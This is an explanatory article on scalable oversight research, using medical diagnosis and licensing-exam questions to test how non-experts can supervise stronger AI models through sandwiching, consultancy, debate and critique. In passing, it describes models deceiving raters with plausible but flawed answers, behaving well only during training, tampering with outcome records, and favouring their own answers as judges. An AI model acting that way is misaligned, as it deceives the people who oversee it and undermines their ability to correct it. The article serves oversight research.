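# Medicine as a testbed for scalable oversight research

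## The supervision problem and the experiment designed to study it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise an AI system reliably even when the system knows more than its supervisor. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which focused on supervisors with too little time to check everything. Lack of time is still part of the problem, but the harder part is supervising when a person can't tell whether an answer is right even with unlimited time.

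Researchers often turn to medicine to study this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public textbook questions on surgery and other subjects, along with a language model to consult. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of worked solutions, with errors marked by experts, in medicine and four other subjects. The field's standard experiment grew out of a proposal that opened with the example of health advice.

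### Why the problem resists direct study

Developers train today's AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and training shifts the model towards the kind that score well. This method assumes that the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) warns that if raters do not check carefully, the model may learn to give answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed.

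Giving raters more information and time would improve their feedback only up to a point. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats missing information as a tractable cause of bad ratings. If a rater cannot check a diagnosis because they haven't seen the patient's blood results, showing them the results fixes the problem. The survey classes task difficulty as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on hard questions even with perfect information and extended time. A rater may have the blood results, for example, but be unable to interpret them. Yet Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers keep using human feedback, it has to stay accurate as AI systems reach and then pass the level of human experts. Having other AI systems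 do the rating would not clearly solve the problem, since machine labels can be brittle, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

To test a method of supervising AI, a researcher needs to know which of the supervisors' verdicts were right. Nobody can know this if the model outperforms every human expert. The supervisors' own reports that they caught every error wouldn't settle the matter, because supervisors who had missed half of the errors would report the same. Recchia and colleagues describe a "dependency trap": people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to come by, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

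Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described another obstacle in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*: no AI system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so techniques for supervising such systems were often unnecessary and cumbersome on existing ones. Better models have been reducing that obstacle, but they make the scoring problem worse.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had proposed a way round both obstacles in 2021. She used the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. It had been trained on a large amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. It did not do so reliably, because it continued whatever text it received, often as a random internet user would. Cotra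 asked how people who understand illness less well than the model does could get the best health advice out of it, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

A model's superior ability does not create this difficulty by itself. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good, but the rules of Go determine who won, and that signal was enough to train it. Cotra was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or summarising a text, where nobody can write an adequate scoring rule and a person has to judge the result.

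Cotra suggested choosing a task and two groups of people so that the model is better than one group and worse than the other, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. She called this sandwiching. (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated it in 2019, as Recchia and colleagues note.) The more capable group makes it possible to score the result. As Cotra acknowledged, the design is deliberately perverse from a commercial point of view. A company that wanted a good product would hire the best overseers it could find, whereas the researcher excludes them from the supervision to practise for a time when no human overseer is good enough.

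None of the projects she sketched were medical. In one, people who cannot code would try to train a coding model as well as expert software engineers can. In another, people who know very little about economics or physics would try to match experts in training a model that answers long questions in the subject. In a third, people would supervise a model that translates between two languages, only one of which they speak fluently. She expected these non-experts to get help from models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, from splitting a problem among many people, and from being better trained themselves.

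Cotra also addressed an objection many safety researchers would make, that her projects do not target the case that frightens them most. In that case, a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is in training, then causes harm afterwards. She called this gap a weakness, but replied that milder forms of such behaviour would probably appear first, where researchers could study them, and that she knew of no comparably tractable work that addressed the problem directly.

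Bowman and colleagues turned the health example into a sandwiching task, in which people who are not clinicians try to prompt or train a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also dated and debunked research and many uninformed social media posts about health. The group might begin by asking each question in many different ways and accepting only answers that the model gives consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not claim that this would always succeed, and the model may also consistently repeat a myth that is common enough online. They offered the task only as an illustration. Their own experiment used exam questions from many subjects and timed reading comprehension, and on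 both, people who questioned a model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided.

### Three parties, two loops and two shortcuts

Bowman and colleagues' design has three parties. The expert evaluators have all the skill and knowledge they need to oversee the task. The non-experts understand what the task is and act in good faith, but lack some of the knowledge they need to do it reliably or to judge a model's performance on it. The model has most or all of that knowledge but does not reliably use it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a little further training on good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when simply asked to do the task.

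The work then proceeds in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to perform reliably, adjusting their approach until they are convinced that it performs well. They may use any tool except help from the experts or anything the experts have already written. This stopping rule matters because the supervisors of a superhuman model would have only their own conviction to go on. The experts examine the model only after the inner loop ends, and they compare it with one that they have carefully supervised themselves.

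The outer loop repeats these rounds, with a revised oversight technique each time. At the end, researchers judge whether any technique of the type under study is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. They hope to find a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without an expert checking the result afterward.

Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who knows too little about software to specify or verify what they want, and the model drafts a requirements document for them. The measure of success is the gap between the model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision.

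The full design is a lot of work, so Bowman and colleagues took two shortcuts, which they called relaxations. One was to keep the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not inspect it or train it further. This excludes many possible techniques, but they argued that a success under the restriction is nearly as good as evidence from the full design, because a person and a model who reliably reach right answers together are already useful, and their answers could later serve as training data.

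They also replaced the experts with labels. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and the experimenters scored them against the answers on file. This is cheap, but it doesn't show how well an expert could have made the same model perform. Kenton and colleagues kept the labels and also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models to save money and time, which left no humans in either role. In a medical experiment, using labels also makes the results depend on the ground truth, the answer against which the experimenters score each verdict, and therefore on whoever supplied it.

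### One patient under four protocols

Medical experiments usually work from vignettes, written descriptions of a patient that stand in for a real consultation. An invented one will do for illustration. A 72-year-old woman has had a headache at her right temple for three weeks, her jaw aches when she chews, and a blood test shows marked inflammation. A doctor would draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain these findings. Hers might begin with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries that often affects those of the head, followed by trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder of a facial nerve, and a problem with the jaw joint. If a surgeon then takes a sample of the artery at her temple and a pathologist finds the inflammation in its wall, she has a confirmed diagnosis, meaning one that rests on a decisive test such as a biopsy, a genetic result or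 an autopsy. (In her case the test is decisive in one direction only. The inflammation can be patchy, and a clean sample does not rule the disease out.)

Suppose the biopsy was positive. The experimenters show the vignette, without the biopsy result, to an overseer with no medical training and offer two options, arteritis or neuralgia. The overseer is the person or weaker model that has to judge the stronger model's answer. The next step depends on the oversight protocol, the fixed procedure by which the overseer gets information from a model and reaches a verdict.

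In **consultancy**, one model argues for an answer the experimenters have assigned to it, and the overseer questions it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the assignment as random and notes that no adversary argues against the model. If the model is assigned neuralgia as its answer, it can say truthfully that chewing often triggers that kind of pain, and it may attribute the blood test result to an unrelated infection. Right and wrong answers are assigned equally often, so an overseer who always accepts the model's answer is correct half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues add that it gives the experiment equal statistical power to detect effects when the model is right and when it is wrong.

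In **open consultancy** the model argues for the answer it has chosen. A good model will usually choose arteritis here. This is much closer to what happens when a patient types her symptoms into a chatbot. If the model is right on three questions out of four, an overseer who accepts every answer scores 75 per cent, which is called the deference baseline. An overseer who scores below it would have done better to accept every answer. The name open consultancy comes from Fabien Roger, who in 2024 described a stricter version in which training rewards the model for convincing its evaluator. Kenton and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues both left that training out. Roger held that it matters because the baseline is too easy to beat without it.

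In **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the overseer. The model arguing for arteritis can now reply that neuralgia comes in electric jolts lasting seconds and does not explain the blood test. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind the protocol, which is that in many domains people find it easier to spot the flaw in a false statement than to verify a true one. If false claims are reliably harder to make than to refute, the honest side has an advantage and training should favour honesty. But they also caution that a model may recognise something from a pattern of small cues that it cannot put into words, and debate could then reward the answer that is easier to defend over the more accurate one. They apply this concern to any field in which pattern recognition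 works better than explicit reasoning, and some kinds of diagnosis seem to fit that description.

Debate gives one of the two models a reason to mislead, which Bowman and colleagues consider an advantage for experiments. Even a normally helpful model then behaves like an untrustworthy one, so the overseer gets a realistic test.

In **critique**, which involves no contest, one model gives an answer and the same model or another describes what is wrong with it. If the answer is neuralgia, a useful critique would point out that it leaves the inflammation unexplained. The overseer still has to decide whether the objection is a good one. Recchia and colleagues report in *FindTheFlaws* that such critiques helped evaluators find about 50 per cent more flaws in text summaries than they found unaided, though they consider such tasks simple compared with problems that require deep expertise.

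Kenton and colleagues also had their judges answer without assistance. This simple baseline is important because a protocol that cannot beat it has added nothing to what the overseer already knew.

### What medicine offers

The first reason to use medicine is that it has many levels of expertise. A sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who are less capable than the model and experts who are more capable. As models improve, the non-experts have to be more skilled, so the experts in one experiment become the non-experts in a later one. Medical students, junior doctors and general practitioners fall between a lay person and a rheumatologist who regularly treats giant cell arteritis, and examinations and licences mark most of the steps.

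Medicine is also attractive because the truth often becomes known eventually. The patient's biopsy can show that she has arteritis, whatever the overseer, the model or her own doctor believed beforehand, and many medical decisions leave records of what happened afterwards. Cotra thought such outcome data could be useful once a model is better than all the experts and the top of the sandwich is missing. In her example, researchers could train one version of a stock-picking model on the judgements of analysts with AI assistance and another on which shares actually rose over a year, then compare the two. She was wary of relying entirely on outcomes to train very capable systems, which might tamper with the instruments that record them, but thought outcomes were reasonable as a check in research. A biopsy result that arrives after the overseer's verdict could serve as the same kind of check.

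If the overseer wrongly settles on arteritis, the woman may take steroids she does not need and suffer their side effects. If the overseer wrongly settles on neuralgia, she may go blind, because untreated arteritis can cut off the blood supply to the eye. The outer loop is supposed to end with an estimate of how harmful a technique's failures would be, and an accuracy score cannot provide this because it counts each mistake as one wrong answer.

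## Overseers from lay people to specialists

For a sandwiching experiment in medicine, researchers can recruit people at six levels.

| Level | What the overseer knows | Certification in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person | Their own symptoms and history, and everyday health knowledge | None |
| Medical student | Basic science, then the common diseases, with little practice | A place at medical school; Step 1 of the national licensing examination, usually after two years |
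| Resident (a doctor in specialist training) | General medicine and a growing part of one field | A medical degree; a full licence usually follows during residency |
| General practitioner | Common conditions of every kind, and when to refer a patient | A licence, a three-year residency and a board examination in family medicine |
| Specialist | One field in depth, including its rare diseases | A licence, a residency, often a further fellowship, and a board examination |
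| Panel | Whatever its members know between them | None; the experimenters choose the members and the rule for settling disagreements |

Researchers use these labels loosely. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) calls its 36 participants physician trainees, a label it uses for medical students and anyone more senior. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) counts five specialists among its eight Polish physicians, but all eight work or train in family or internal medicine, so they belong on or near the general practitioner's row. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who provide a good deal of everyday care, don't fit neatly on any row.

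There seems to be no published comparison of hourly costs at each level. People with more training are generally paid more and are scarcer, and the time each judgement takes gives a rough idea of the total cost. Hao and colleagues' trainees spent an average of 3.28 minutes answering an exam-style question and marking which sentences of the case mattered, so their 6,224 answers took about 340 hours. Only 2,918 (47 per cent) were correct, although most of the trainees had passed Step 1. Wrong answers took them as long as right ones, so response times would not have revealed the mistakes.

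Specialists can compare AI answers quickly once an experimenter has recruited them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions in their own specialty. The median comparison took 127 seconds, and at that pace all 1,156 would take about 41 hours. However, the study needed raters across 30 specialties, and two minutes is too short to check many references.

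Two physicians who compared the same pair of answers agreed only 74 to 77 per cent of the time. Suppose each comparison had one right answer out of two, and the raters made their mistakes independently. (Real comparisons allow ties and are partly a matter of taste.) Two raters with accuracy p would both be right or both be wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 75 per cent then implies that each rater is right about 85 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 94 per cent. This higher accuracy is the reason to use a panel, but it depends on the raters making independent errors, and doctors who learned from the same textbooks probably share some of theirs.

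### Testing a pair of levels

Let a_N be the accuracy of the non-experts working alone, a_M the accuracy of the model and a_E the accuracy of the experts, all on the same kind of question. The sandwiching condition is

a_N < a_M < a_E.

If the left-hand side fails, the overseers would do better on average by ignoring the model. If the right-hand side fails, the experts can't be relied on to mark the model's answers at the end.

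*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with a single diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83 per cent, four radiology trainees averaged 45 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30 per cent. An experiment with trainees as the overseers needs a model that scores above the trainees and below the specialists, so GPT-5 would not have been suitable. Three months later, the group tested a newer model, and *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 51 per cent, which now seems to meet the condition.

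With only 50 cases, though, the margin of error on the model's 51 per cent is about 14 points either way. The 32-point gap between the model and the radiologists exceeds its margin of about 17 points, but the six-point gap between the model and the trainees is well within the margin of error. If two groups scoring near 50 per cent answered separate sets of questions, each group would need about 530 questions before a six-point gap exceeded its margin. They would need fewer if both answered the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

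The trainees' 45 per cent is also doubtful, because the original paper's breakdown by type of image gives them 57 per cent on CT, 58 per cent on MRI and 53 per cent on X-rays. No weighted average of these could be as low as 45 per cent. Weighted by the number of cases, they average about 56 per cent, which would put Gemini 3.0 Pro below the trainees.

An experimenter who wants to use a pair of levels of expertise should therefore run a pilot. The non-experts, the model and the experts each answer the same few hundred questions without help, and the experiment goes ahead only if both gaps are larger than their margins of error.

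The pilot has to use the same task as the main experiment, because how a model compares with lay people and physicians can depend on the task. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that gave 48 written cases to GPT-3, the model in Cotra's original example. Its diagnoses were better than those of lay people and close to those of physicians. On triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, it was closer to the lay people. The same model and groups were therefore usable for a sandwiching experiment on diagnosis, but doubtful for one on triage.

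### Why the levels are not one scale

Real expertise is less orderly than the table suggests, since a person higher in it doesn't always know everything that the people below know. In the invented case of the woman with a headache and an aching jaw, the two options belong to different specialists, since rheumatologists treat giant cell arteritis and neurologists treat trigeminal neuralgia. Either specialist might be a poor judge of a skin rash that a general practitioner sees every week.

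*First, do NOHARM* (2025) draws on 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician asked a specialist about a patient and the specialist read the chart and replied. These consultations already provide a step up in expertise from generalist to specialist, but only because each question went, as is normal practice, to someone in a suitable field. Reviewers are less dependable outside their field. In a blinded review of AI and physician answers for discharged patients, *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) traced most of the larger deviations to complex cases and to questions outside the reviewing physician's main field.

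Experts in different countries may also give different answers and each be right by local standards. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese test based on Chinese clinical guidelines. Clinicians from more than 500 institutions reviewed the items and marked where practitioners could legitimately disagree. An American specialist taking the test might lose points for following American guidelines.

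Patients know facts that doctors learn only if someone asks. The woman with the headache may have lost the sight in one eye for a minute yesterday and not thought to mention it, though it would make arteritis far more urgent. Singhal and colleagues observe that whether symptoms are worrying depends on the person's history, so the best reply to a health question may be another question. A vignette hides this problem because its writer has already collected the facts. Nkansah and colleagues cite research in which replacing vignettes with simulated conversations changed models' accuracy, often lowering it. In an experiment based on conversations, the lay person knows more about the patient than any other participant does, despite knowing the least about medicine.

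People at the same level of expertise also differ in accuracy. Nkansah and colleagues tested Doctorina, a commercial medical chatbot, against their eight physicians. It beat each physician on the cases that physician had seen, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Each physician saw only about 30 cases, so some of that spread is chance. Even so, the average accuracy of two or three general practitioners may be a poor estimate for general practitioners as a whole.

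### How the upper gap closed

When Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, some potential human overseers were still more capable than the model, which was a language model with extra training on medical questions. Singhal and colleagues had physicians compare its answers with other physicians' answers to 1,066 questions that consumers might ask. The raters preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth, inaccurate or irrelevant content.

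A small pilot in the same paper is more useful for planning a sandwiching experiment. It used 20 questions that specialists had sent to a Stanford consultation service during ordinary care. Med-PaLM 2, a group of generalists and a group of specialists each answered them. Specialist raters preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65 per cent of the time, while generalist raters liked the two about equally. Both groups of raters preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60 per cent of the time. On these questions, the model probably did better than the generalists and worse than the specialists, although 20 questions are too few to be sure. The generalist raters did not detect the model's apparent advantage over generalists. Singhal and colleagues concluded that measuring further progress would require highly specialised raters and work on scalable oversight.

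In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write the conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria, and its judgements matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors' judgements matched each other.

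OpenAI also tested whether physicians could improve the models' answers. According to approximate figures in Louie Peters's *AI Passes Physician-Level Responses in OpenAI's HealthBench*, physicians writing alone scored about 0.13 out of 1. Models from September 2024 scored about 0.28, and physicians who started from those models' answers raised the score to about 0.31. Answers from April 2025 models scored about 0.48 to 0.49 whether or not a physician had worked on them.

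The score of 0.13 is weak evidence about medical knowledge because the criteria reward long chat-style replies, which doctors do not normally write, as OpenAI acknowledged. The editing result is harder to dismiss because the physicians began with an answer in the right style. That answer still missed more than half of the available points, and the physicians added almost none of them. Peters suggests they may simply have lacked practice in working with AI.

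Doctors had written the criteria, so the medical profession knew what the answers lacked, but an individual doctor editing an answer did not supply it. A perfect HealthBench score means satisfying the panel that wrote the criteria, so the benchmark can show that a model has overtaken individual physicians but never that it has overtaken the panel.

The successor test, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), moved the comparison up to specialists. It collected tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT and had physicians in the matching specialty answer them, with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 43.7, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. OpenAI built the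 test and sells the winning product, but it deliberately over-represented conversations that were difficult for its own recent models, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

Two months later, in June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that a panel of physicians rated the free GPT-5.5 Instant above physicians who had unlimited time and the internet but no AI. The panel also found that the model failed less often than the physicians to ask for missing context or to fit its advice to local healthcare, two areas where one might have expected people to keep an advantage.

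Preferences and rubrics may exaggerate the models' lead, because length affects what raters like. On a smaller set of consumer questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long and the physicians' was 338. Feng and colleagues did not include physicians' answers, but each of their four AI systems won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but a specialist with two minutes to compare two fluent answers may also rate one as more accurate because it is more thorough.

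Nkansah and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scoring diagnoses against a reference. In their September 2026 study, physicians and models questioned simulated patients in Polish across 150 primary care cases. The physicians' leading diagnosis matched the reference in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 70.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 82 per cent for Doctorina. The exact figures deserve caution because most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, and the patients and their reference diagnoses were synthetic. But the general-purpose models also beat the physicians, and the company had less reason to favour them.

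Averages can hide experts who are right where the model is wrong. Such experts would still be useful, but there was little sign of them here. All five AI systems missed the diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case also missed it.

Older evidence is less favourable to the models. Nkansah and colleagues cite a review of 83 studies in which generative AI did about as well as physicians overall but worse than expert physicians. The review covers earlier models and rated 76 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias. They also cite work on cases derived from real patient data, in which models did worse than physicians, and even worse when they had to collect the information step by step. Separate studies examine how well physicians score on published case records and whether they do better with a model's help.

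### Which pairings still work

In sandwiching experiments, lay people can still serve as the non-experts for most written medical questions, because the model knows far more than they do, although they may not be able to draw that knowledge out of it. It is harder to find experts who are more capable than the model. General practitioners no longer qualify with current models, and it is doubtful that specialists do on written questions, even in their own field.

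Experimenters can restore the sandwiching condition by choosing a weaker model. A model of Med-PaLM 2's ability would probably still fall between generalists and specialists, though a pilot with far more than 20 questions would be needed to confirm this. Using a weaker model is a reasonable way to compare oversight protocols, since the comparison depends on the size of the gap between overseer and model, but it can't reveal mistakes that only stronger models make.

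Hard radiology images are the other candidate. Radiologists led Gemini 3.0 Pro by 32 points in November 2025, so lay people or students could have overseen the model while radiologists checked the result. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a second, 200-case version of the radiology test, in which many models gave wrong findings with full confidence. Models have improved quickly since 2025, so the gap should be measured again before anyone relies on it.

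Other AI systems cannot yet replace the missing experts. Feng and colleagues had three models repeat the specialists' comparisons. The models generally picked the same winner but ranked the other systems differently. On a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relation, their average agreement with the specialists ranged from −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, to 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining the models' votes gave −0.07.

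Once the model is better than the available experts, their opinions also fail as labels. If an expert is right on 85 per cent of two-option questions, a model is right on 95 per cent, and their errors are independent, the model would score about 82 per cent against the expert's labels. This is how often both are right or both are wrong (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15). A perfect model would score 85 per cent, while an overseer who gave the same answers as the expert, including the mistakes, would score 100. An experiment that used these labels would reward protocols that lead people to the expert's errors.

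A recorded truth such as a biopsy result removes that ceiling, provided it does not depend on the same experts' opinion. The record then replaces a_E, the condition becomes a_N < a_M, and specialists can serve as overseers.

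## Licensing exam questions as an answer key

Biopsy results take time and money to collect. An exam comes with an answer key, meaning the answers its authors marked as correct, and an experimenter can score thousands of verdicts against it for almost nothing. The best-known medical set of this kind is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*

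Jin and colleagues built MedQA from 61,097 multiple-choice questions from medical exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A "MedQA score" usually means a score on the American part, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Jin and colleagues took the American questions from three exam revision websites, Medbullets, Amboss and Lecturio, and describe the collection as a mixture of real and mock exam questions. Revision companies therefore probably wrote many of the answer keys.

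Each American question has four options, one of them correct. The researchers deleted a fifth, incorrect option for copyright reasons. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a test or something else that depends on working out what is wrong with the patient.

In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but no bacteria grow from it in culture. The options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis, and the keyed answer is chlamydia. Many people with no medical training would choose it too, because of the trip. The vignette doesn't include a chlamydia test and the man is presumably invented, so the key records what the question writer thought most likely,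 not a confirmed diagnosis.

A harder question concerns a newborn whose mother has badly controlled diabetes and injects insulin. An hour after birth the baby is jittery, then has what looks like a seizure. One option for the cause is that the mother's insulin crossed the placenta, and another is that the baby's own insulin-producing cells have overgrown. The answer key gives the second, because the mother's sugar crosses the placenta and her insulin mostly does not. A lay overseer would need help with this question, since the first option sounds obvious and a model could argue for it plausibly.

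Similar question sets exist for other countries' exams. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) describes 68,119 questions from China's licensing exam, each with five options.

### From question to score

To use these questions in an oversight experiment, the experimenters first hide the key. The overseer answers each question alone, which gives the unaided baseline. The overseer then works with the model under the chosen protocol and picks one option as the final answer. A short program compares that choice with the key. Overseers can't have a search engine, because the questions and answers are online.

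The experimenters then compare the assisted score with the unaided one and, in open consultancy, with the deference baseline. They can also count how often the overseer overruled the model on the questions it got wrong, which is closer to what oversight is for. The main advantage of the method is that no clinician has to take part, but this is also its main danger.

### A model with few mistakes left

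When MedQA appeared, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7 per cent of the American test questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. OpenAI's Codex reached 60.2 per cent in 2022, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5 per cent in 2023. In 2024 Google's Med-Gemini, which could search the web, scored 91.1 per cent.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested fourteen models on MedQA. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first with 94.66 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for human experts in earlier work. The record may be higher, since the paper did not test some of the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

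A score of 94.66 per cent means the model disagreed with the key on 68 of the 1,273 questions. In an open consultancy experiment with 100 questions, the overseer would see about five of these disagreements. Catching half of them, without rejecting any right answers, would raise the score from about 95 to 97 per cent, but with so few cases, luck could easily produce the same result. Showing overseers 100 of the model's mistakes would take nearly 1,900 questions, more than the test set contains.

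Consultancy and debate avoid this shortage because the experimenters assign wrong answers for models to defend. But a model told to defend lupus in the case of the man from Cancun is not making the kind of mistake it would make on its own. Another solution would be to use only the questions the model gets wrong, but this also selects questions with faulty answer keys.

### How many keys are wrong

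The most thorough check of MedQA's test set comes from the Med-Gemini paper, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu et al., 2024). Eighteen American primary care physicians took part, and at least three examined each question. They first answered without the key and reported whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure. They then saw the key and could change their answer or stand by it. They averaged 255 seconds per question, so the check took at least 270 hours of physicians' time.

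Saab and colleagues combined the ratings by repeatedly drawing committees of three from each question's raters. When the vote had to be unanimous, the committees found a wrong key in an average of 2.9 per cent of questions, missing information in 3.8 per cent and more than one right answer in 0.7 per cent. Under a majority vote, the researchers discarded up to 20.9 per cent of the questions.

The 2.9 per cent figure is quite uncertain. The physicians' answers to the same question overlapped by about 50 per cent on average before they saw the key, and by about 75 per cent afterwards. Some had presumably recognised a better answer, but others may have deferred to the key, in which case the true error rate is higher. It could also be lower, because primary care physicians were judging questions from every specialty and had no instructions to look anything up. Clinicians have also disputed the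 keys to difficult questions in other collections.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for bad keys with less effort, by studying the questions that every model missed. All twelve of their main models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions across MedQA and three other sets. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 107 keys, and it judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician confirmed this, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. An AI audit would also be an odd basis for an oversight experiment, since it relies on the kind of judgement that the experiment is supposed to test.

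Removing the doubtful questions did not change the order of the twelve models. Errors in the answer key have little effect on a ranking because they lower every good model's score by a similar amount. An oversight experiment is more vulnerable to these errors because it concentrates on the few answers marked wrong.

### What wrong keys do to a good overseer

Suppose an experiment uses 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 3 per cent of them, and the model gives the correct answer 98 per cent of the time, whether or not the key is right.

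| | Key right (970 questions) | Key wrong (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Model truly right | 950.6, marked right | 29.4, marked wrong |
| Model truly wrong | 19.4, marked wrong | 0.6, mostly marked wrong |

The last cell includes the word "mostly" because the model's wrong answer may match the key. If the model chooses evenly among the three wrong options, a third of these answers match, leaving 0.4 marked wrong. The total marked wrong is then 19.4 + 29.4 + 0.4, or about 49, and the key is wrong on about 30 of them.

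An overseer who is never mistaken would overrule the model on the 19 or so questions where it is wrong and the key is right, and side with it on the 29 where only the key is wrong. She would score 97 per cent overall, against a deference baseline of 95.1, so she would appear to have helped a little. But the experimenters will also want to know how many of the model's mistakes she caught, and according to the key that is 19 out of 49, or 39 per cent. She would seem to have accepted most of the rest out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

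The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is truly right 90 per cent of the time, the program marks about 126 of its answers wrong, and 23 per cent of those are on questions with a bad key. The share rises to 61 per cent at 98 per cent accuracy and to 86 per cent at 99.5 per cent.

In practice the share may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the key doesn't influence a model's answers, which apparently wasn't true of Med-Gemini. When Saab and colleagues removed the questions with missing information or wrong keys, its score rose only from 91.1 to 91.8 per cent, so about 16 of its roughly 113 answers marked wrong were on the removed questions. About 37 questions had a disputed key, so Med-Gemini must have given the disputed answer on more than half of them. Either the physicians were wrong about many of those keys, or the model had learned to answer as the question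 writers do. The second explanation is plausible, because Med-Gemini's training included MedQA's 10,178 training questions, which came from the same websites as the test questions.

Experimenters can correct many of the errors in the answer key by having physicians recheck the answers marked wrong. Three physicians working at the pace of Google's raters would need about 10 hours for 49 questions, compared with more than 200 hours for all 1,000. The physicians should not know which answer the key lists as correct. They should also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key gets credit for it.

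### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. MedQA has been public since 2020, and its questions were on revision sites before that, so some exposure is very likely. Finding out how much that exposure contributes to the scores is harder.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. On MedQA and two similar sets, the best models succeeded about a quarter of the time and the weakest 9.3 per cent. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4 per cent of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 per cent of those they could not.

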